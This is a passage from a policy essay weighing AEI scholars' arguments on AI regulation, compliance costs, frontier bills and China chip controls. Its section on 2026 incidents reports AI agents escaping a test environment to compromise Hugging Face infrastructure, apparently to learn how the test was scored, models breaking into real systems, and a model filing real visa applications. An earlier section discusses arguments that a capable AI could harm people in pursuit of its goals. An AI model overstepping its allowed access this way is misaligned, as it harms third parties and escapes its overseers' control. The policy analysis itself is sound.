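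A larger problem is that Rinehart's ten-year dollar totals appear to be about ten times too high, though the hours in the table do not depend on them. The official figures for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or about $765 million over a decade before discounting. Rinehart reports $4 billion to $7 billion. For automated decisions, the official figures add up to at most $3.1 billion, and he reports $18 billion to $28 billion.

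In September 2025 Rinehart applied the method, with Google's Gemini added, to AB 1018, a California bill covering automated systems that help make important decisions about people. He found that most estimates fell between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, and that the cost to the whole economy could reach the trillions even if only 5 percent of businesses had to comply. He warned that his way of matching the bill to industries overstates the total. The cost per firm also looks too high. Claude's estimate for a developer reached $8.3 million over the decade but only $132,000 in the first year, so the other nine years would have to average about $900,000 each.

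The state's own figures are better evidence that AB 1018 would be expensive. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million initially and about $24 million a year after that. The State Water Board warned that the bill's definition could cover Excel workbooks.

In Rinehart's work, broad rules on the use of AI require far more compliance work than rules for frontier models. For New York's RAISE Act, which applies to frontier developers, his models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly one full-time employee. Even at Claude's high figure, the BIS rule would have taken 15 companies about 17,000 hours in total. By the official estimate, California's risk assessments would take 6.3 million hours if all 52,326 companies under the state's privacy law had to do them.

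This evidence supports Rinehart's objection to a single rule for restaurants, banks and power companies, but it gives little reason to regulate uses before models. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper proposes applying frontier AI rules to large developers as companies, much as governments supervise banks and insurers. That would spare the small firms that Howell and Rinehart worry about.

### State laws and a federal standard

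Costs rise again if every state writes its own rules. By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI-related bills, more than in all of 2024, according to *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, published by the free-market think tank FREOPP. Rinehart noted that Colorado's AI bill and a Connecticut proposal contain provisions like California's. A company that operates nationally could have to do similar paperwork several times, though the second version should take less work if the states copy one another.

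President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and signed an executive order on it a month later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

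For someone who shares Rinehart's concern about costs, a single federal standard is better than fifty state standards only if its requirements are reasonably light. A federal law as broad as AB 1018 could cost more than a patchwork of narrow state laws.

### The backlash against data centers

Government can also slow AI by restricting data centers. In *The AI Backlash Will Hurt the People Politicians Want to Help*, Mark Jamison and Lily Haak (2026) describe how both parties came to see data centers as a political liability before the 2026 elections. Candidates who had celebrated the jobs and tax revenue began to restrict the projects, saying they were protecting people from higher electricity bills, environmental damage and the growing influence of AI. As the title indicates, Jamison and Haak think the restrictions will hurt those same people.

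Voters largely disagreed, siding against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states on November 3, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

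Jamison and Haak have a point about lost tax revenue, which a town gives up immediately. But the noise, the water use and some of the cost of new power lines fall on people nearby, while the computing serves customers everywhere. A town's residents could lose or gain from a project, depending on how much tax the owner pays and who pays for the extra electricity. A defender of markets could reasonably ask the companies to offer better terms before concluding that the voters were mistaken.

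### Would AI have a reason to harm people?

The case for sector regulation is weakest if a frontier model could cause a catastrophe that no court could remedy. Jim Harper, who writes mostly about privacy, thinks this fear is misplaced. He writes in *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us* (2026) that an AI "loosed on the world" would "simply have no reason or impulse to do us any harm."

He may be right about impulse, because software did not evolve by fighting over food or rank, as animals did. But a machine with any goal has a reason to remove whatever stands in its way. A fishing crew with no ill will toward dolphins still drowns them in its nets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence*. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), which criticizes the argument, summarizes it as the claim that a machine far more intelligent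 than people would pursue its own goals by manipulating them or even using their bodies as raw material.

To answer this objection, Harper would need to show that AI systems will use only harmless methods or that people will be able to stop those that don't. His confidence also fits poorly with Howell's first premise, because if nobody knows what these models can do, it is hard to be sure that they would leave people alone.

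In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) criticizes people who raise alarms about AI. He traces calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion, on both left and right, to the risk and disruption of a dynamic economy. The abundance movement wants government to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure, so he had some reason to expect its members to agree with him.

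Pethokoukis published the post on September 21, after two weeks of warnings from inside the industry. Franzen (2026) recounts these warnings in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI, a much weaker measure than a permanent ban. People who chose to build the technology are unlikely to be motivated by a dislike of technological change. Even where Pethokoukis is right that timidity motivates a warning, the warning may still be correct.

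Lorica (2026), writing from outside AEI in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also prefers existing law and sector rules, but his objection to a ban is more practical. He asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would prohibit. It is unclear, for example, whether it would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to speed up a training program. A vague ban could cover ordinary tools, including those on which Pethokoukis's forecast of productivity gains depends.

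### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

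In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a review of four break-ins by its own models. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

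These models had been working on cybersecurity tests, so it is not very surprising that they attacked something. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October, which began with a harmless task. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

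None of these cases suggests malice, so they are consistent with Harper's view that AI has no impulse to harm people. But the models did intrude on real systems because it helped them finish a task, as predicted in the reply to Harper. The damage was far from catastrophic, and people stopped it. These incidents can't show whether people could stop a much more capable model.

The incidents count more against a different AEI argument. In 2024 Howell said that developers already had good reason to make their systems safe, since releasing harmful ones was not in their interest. OpenAI and Anthropic had that incentive, but their precautions still failed during testing, before the question of release came up. Howell has kept to her view, and in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) she told AI leaders to look for solutions themselves instead of passing the problem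 to politicians.

### The frontier bills before Congress

The Hugging Face break-in exposes a gap in sector regulation. No bank or hospital was using the agents, so no bank or health regulator was responsible for them. General law still applied, and California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, Howell will have a good example of general law addressing harm from AI, although a lawsuit can come only after the damage.

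Members of Congress want the government to act earlier. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so companies would not get the single standard that Trump asked for.

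- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

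The case for such powers is that a dangerous ability can do damage before any industry adopts the model, and that a flaw in one model can reach every industry that uses it. A regulator that examines the model once could catch problems that a dozen agencies would otherwise each have to find. The incidents support the claim about early damage better than the claim about shared flaws.

Schiff's bill comes closest to the precautionary principle that Howell rejects, and her objection applies to it with some force because an official would have to decide that a model was safe without knowing everything it could do. Lorica raises a similar problem about testing models inside the labs, asking who sets the criteria and who decides. Approval before release also would not, by itself, have prevented an accident during OpenAI's own test. Evaluators working in the company would have had a better chance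 of preventing one.

Howell's position on liability is less convincing. She argued in 2024 that developers should not bear all the risk of a technology that benefits everyone. That argument is sensible when a hospital misuses a good model, but it is less useful in the case of Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test.

Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any bill would also have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Yet in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports.

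One AEI scholar, John Bailey, already supports rules for frontier developers. In AEI's October 2026 report *Regulating the Frontier*, he reviewed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three rely on transparency, published safety plans and incident reports, and Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point." He and Howell both think AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Howell concludes that government should hold back, while Bailey would require companies to publish their safety commitments so that others can hold them to those commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus around such plans and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

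Bailey's approach costs little and leaves developers free to choose their methods, so it fits most of the market-oriented premises. Its weakness is in the details of the laws. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify European authorities, but the European rules do not require an independent investigation. Judging by Rinehart's compliance hours for the RAISE Act, a lower threshold would cost a frontier developer little, and regulators would no longer have to depend on companies to volunteer the facts.

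## China, a slowdown and human nature: where AEI scholars disagree

Most AEI scholars start from similar views on domestic regulation. Those views are less useful for deciding China policy, where free trade can conflict with national security, and for judging how AI affects its users.

### Whether to slow frontier research

Dario Amodei called for "pacing" frontier AI in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then did the same. Parrack's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026) defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while companies keep deploying AI. A government could, for example, cap the computing power labs use for research. The fear is that AI systems that help build their successors could improve faster than people can control them. By mid-September, AI topped the agenda for a coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi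 Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

Hal Brands, who teaches international relations at Johns Hopkins University, argued on September 16 in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that the United States can do both, provided it gets "serious about ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint." Brands is hawkish on China. A year earlier, in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (Brands, 2025), he wrote that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules. He called the American lead perilous, partly because Trump was "gutting policies that might hold Beijing back."

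Howell, writing nine days after Brands, would leave the solution to AI leaders. Her route is quicker because a company can slow its own research without waiting for a law. Its engineers also know more about its systems than any official does. By then, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. That supports Howell's doubts about politicians, but it is also a reason to want slower progress.

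But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Even if every American lab agreed to slow down, they could not commit a Chinese lab to do the same. Only governments can meet Brands's condition, so his position depends on the politicians whom Howell would rather leave out.

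### How large the lead is, and whether China would agree

Brands's argument depends on how far ahead the United States is. Parrack estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China but leads by only a few months in research. He thinks the United States has room to slow frontier AI development because China would need years to close the gap in computing power.

Suppose the United States has 90 units of computing power, China has 10, and each uses half for research. If American labs cut their research from 45 units to 15, they would still use three times the 5 units that Chinese labs use. They would have 75 units left to run models for customers, scientists and the military.

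These estimates also give some reason for caution. If so much more computing power has produced a lead of only a few months, Chinese labs must be good at using limited computing power efficiently or at learning from American work. If the leading American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might catch up quickly, or they might slow down too if much of their progress comes from learning from those labs. Which effect would be larger is unclear, so Brands has good reason to ask for reciprocity.

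The value of a few months' lead depends on how AI develops. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chris Miller (2025), a professor at Tufts University and nonresident senior fellow at AEI, doubts that AI is approaching a threshold beyond which progress would suddenly accelerate. He expects AI to change the economy through many uses over many years. If he is right, the United States would lose little by giving up a few months of research, but it would also have less reason to do so. If he is wrong, a short lead could be decisive, and slowing down would be both most useful and most risky.

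China would also have to agree. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling." China's refusal would pose a problem for Brands, who wants China to show restraint while the United States stays ahead. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that neither country is ready to slow down but that they still have plenty to discuss.

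Then someone would have to check that China kept its word. Inspectors could in principle count chips and measure how much electricity a data center uses, but a better training method would be much harder to detect. Miller cites press reports that major Chinese firms train advanced models in data centers abroad because they can't get enough chips at home, so inspections inside China would miss part of the work. China still depends heavily on foreign chips, so outsiders have a rough idea of how much computing power it has, but they will know less as Chinese factories produce more chips.

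### Free markets and chip controls

Parrack argues that the American lead in chips leaves room for a slowdown. AEI scholars disagree about how much the government should do to protect that lead.

Phil Gramm would rely mainly on markets. He is an AEI fellow, former economics professor and former Texas senator who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, according to Hartley and Gramm (2026), a Hoover Institution podcast. In AEI's *American Exceptionalism Will Win AI* (November 2026), Gramm and Brian Gross credit America's technological edge to "economic freedom, individual initiative, competitive markets and the world's best talent." They would keep that edge by preserving and improving this system.

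In *AI needs an innovative free market to grow* (2025), Mark Jamison makes a similar case with numbers. He says it is no accident that American companies released 40 major AI models in 2024, while China released 15 and Europe three. His free-market explanation fits the United States and Europe but fits China poorly, since China released five times as many models as Europe under much heavier state direction. The size of the home market, the supply of engineers and the money available must matter too.

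Miller told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that leadership in AI depends on three inputs.

| Input | United States | China | Who leads, according to Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Leads chip production with partners such as Taiwan and South Korea | Less than 5 percent of Western capacity for chips below 7 nanometers in 2026 and 2027 | United States, by a wide margin |
| Electricity | Data centers used about 4 percent of supply in 2024 and could use 12 percent by 2028 | Could have 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030 | China, by a wide margin |
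| Talent | Origin of 18 percent of leading AI researchers, employer of 42 percent (2023 estimate) | Origin of 47 percent, employer of 28 percent (2023 estimate) | United States, but its lead is shrinking |

Gramm could accept most of what Miller recommends on electricity and talent. Large data centers in Virginia reportedly wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and Miller wants faster permits. He also wants the United States to attract more of the world's best researchers. About 40 percent of the top researchers from China worked there in 2023, but Miller says they are now much less likely to come. The young teams behind DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model alarmed investors in early 2025, had no chance to study abroad during the pandemic.

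Miller wants the government to restrict trade in chips. He warned the senators that large-scale sales of advanced chips to China would undermine the American lead. Brands had made a similar argument in *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*. He wrote that even Chinese companies admit export controls have slowed them, and he thought Trump was wrong to give up such controls voluntarily.

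### The lithography loophole

Ryan Fedasiuk, an AEI fellow, and Julia Torres, a research assistant there, want tighter controls on chipmaking machines. Their April 2026 AEI report, *The Lithography Loophole*, deals with lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has banned their export to China since 2019.

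ASML's older machines use deep ultraviolet light, which prints coarser circuits. A factory can print finer ones by exposing the same layer two, three or four times. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produced 7-nanometer chips this way in 2022. The method is expensive and wasteful. SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC, and as few as one chip in five may work.

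Fedasiuk and Torres make a rough estimate of what these machines can produce:

1. ASML shipped 129 of the relevant older machines worldwide in 2024. China accounted for about 70 percent of sales, so Chinese buyers probably received about 90.
2. Each machine can make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year.
3. A modern 7-nanometer chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen critical layers need two or four passes each.
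4. The 90 machines could therefore start several million wafers a year, even with many defects.

"Several million" looks somewhat high. Running nonstop, the machines could make about 216 million passes a year. At 100 passes per wafer, that is enough for about two million wafers, or more if other machines print the simpler layers.

Still, their main conclusion would hold even with a large error. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, wants 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. These are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and one AI chip package can contain several. If each wafer yielded only ten good dies, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers.

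However, Huawei may be held back by its memory supply rather than by lithography, since extra lithography machines are of limited use without enough memory. Fedasiuk and Torres also name memory and packaging as bottlenecks, and Miller says Huawei imports most or all of its high-bandwidth memory from South Korea.

Fedasiuk and Torres wrote in July that Huawei was "on the cusp" of making advanced AI chips by the millions (*In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, 2026). This is compatible with a large American lead, since their own April report puts China's output at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led industry, but they worry about how fast the gap could close. A few months earlier, Miller saw little evidence that China was close to catching up.

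The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, also considers older machines the main danger. According to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), China has reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, but it won't be commercially viable before 2030. CNAS's support is only partly independent, because Fedasiuk and Torres took their 70 percent figure from CNAS.

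They recommend three controls:

- **Capability.** Regulators should judge a machine by measurable features, such as how precisely it aligns one layer with the next, instead of by what the buyer promises to make.
- **Country.** Officials should presume that they will deny any export of advanced lithography machines to China. Current rules mostly restrict named companies, so an unlisted firm can buy what a listed one can't.
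- **Servicing.** Allied governments should stop ASML from maintaining the relevant machines already in China, which need specialized work about every six months.

China could try to buy the parts separately and assemble them. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that this is a real risk but think it would be much slower than buying a whole machine, and they would later extend the controls to vital components. As a last resort, if the Netherlands and Japan refused to cooperate, they would have Washington claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. They expect friction with the Dutch, probable Chinese retaliation and lost sales for ASML, which got more than a third of its 2024 revenue from China.

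### Why a defender of markets might support export controls

Adam Smith defended free trade but supported restrictions on foreign shipping because he thought defense mattered more than wealth. A chip sale can benefit the buyer and seller but put other people at risk, for example if the chips end up in a Chinese weapons program. Those people could not sue China, so the after-the-fact law that Howell favors at home would not protect them. SMIC and Huawei also accept costs that would make little sense for most chipmakers, so the market alone may not stop them.

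Export controls still conflict with parts of the market-oriented case. A presumption of denial makes the seller justify a sale before any harm has occurred, much like the precautionary principle that Howell rejects for AI. Controls also take revenue from companies that could spend it on research, and give Chinese firms a stronger reason to build their own machines. Fedasiuk and Torres believe doing nothing would be "far costlier," but they don't estimate the two costs. A skeptic could fairly ask for that comparison before supporting each new restriction.

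The controls matter for Brands's proposal too. If Salib is right that China will agree to pace its research only under threat, the United States needs something China wants and can't easily replace. Advanced chips and the machines that make them are the obvious candidates.

In *Winning the AI race isn't about building better AI*, Jamison (2026) suggests a different way to stay ahead. America already leads in developing AI, Jamison writes, and must now lead in using it effectively. Miller also says leadership requires every sector of the economy to apply AI broadly. On that view, slow adoption by hospitals and factories could hurt the country more than a few months' delay in developing the most advanced AI.

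### The Council on AI Ethics

The scholars debating China assume that the main questions are how fast AI should advance and who should lead. The Council on AI Ethics, which M. Anthony Mills leads at CTSE, starts by asking what AI means for human life. It is modeled on the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in 2001 to advise him on subjects such as cloning and stem cells. Leon Kass, now a senior fellow emeritus at AEI, was the bioethics council's first chairman.

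The 19 members of Mills's council include professors of theology, law and engineering, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, a specialist who evaluates AI for Duke University's health system, and the editor of The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. None has a listed post at an AI company. Three work at AEI: Mills, Yuval Levin and Christine Rosen.

Levin directs AEI's social, cultural and constitutional studies and was once on the staff of the Bush council. Rosen, a senior fellow, wrote *The Extinction of Experience*, a 2024 book about what people lose when technology replaces direct contact with other people and the physical world. Like Mills, they come to AI from outside the economics of innovation, which shapes much of AEI's other AI work.

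Brian J. A. Boyd wrote the council's founding statement, with contributions from Bill Drexel and Matt Elmore. In *Off-Loading Ourselves*, Boyd starts from the experience of using advanced AI systems, which leaves people "impressed by their capabilities and unsettled about our own." He asks whether reason defines human beings or whether the capacity to love is more essential. If love matters more, AI seems less threatening, because a machine that reasons better than people does less to lower their standing.

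Boyd calls job loss, bias and the balance between speed and safety vital concerns. But he thinks people should have a better answer to "who are we, and who do we hope to become?" before they decide what to do about AI. He doesn't expect a pluralistic society to agree on one set of answers, but he expects people to find common concerns because they share a human nature.

James Pethokoukis uses a different standard, judging transformative AI by its socioeconomic effects. If a student lets AI write her essays, keeps her grades up and saves ten hours a week, an economist may count that as a gain. Someone who starts with Boyd's question would also ask whether she is learning to think through problems herself, and might object to the tool even if it were safe, cheap and accurate.

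Boyd's main job is as liaison to religious groups in the United States for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned against building superintelligence. Pethokoukis blames calls to ban superintelligence on an aversion to risk and disruption. AEI has therefore published a critic of the movement and given a prominent role to someone who works for one of the movement's leading organizations. It can do both because council members, like AEI's scholars, speak for themselves. The council also says it wants to widen the debate beyond a choice between rapid development and precautionary restraint.

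A member of Congress might find this frustrating. She can't decide whether to vote for Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act based on a discussion of human nature, and AI companies will keep releasing models while the council deliberates. But the council says its questions "precede and inform policy design."

That reply is persuasive for some policies. Lawmakers need some view of what friendship does for a child before they decide whether companies may sell AI companions to children, and Will Rinehart's compliance estimates don't include one. The reply is less persuasive for urgent safety rules, because Congress can require OpenAI to report a break-in without first agreeing on what makes people human.

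In 2002 the Bush council unanimously recommended a ban on cloning to produce children, but its members split over cloning for medical research, with ten of seventeen supporting a four-year moratorium.
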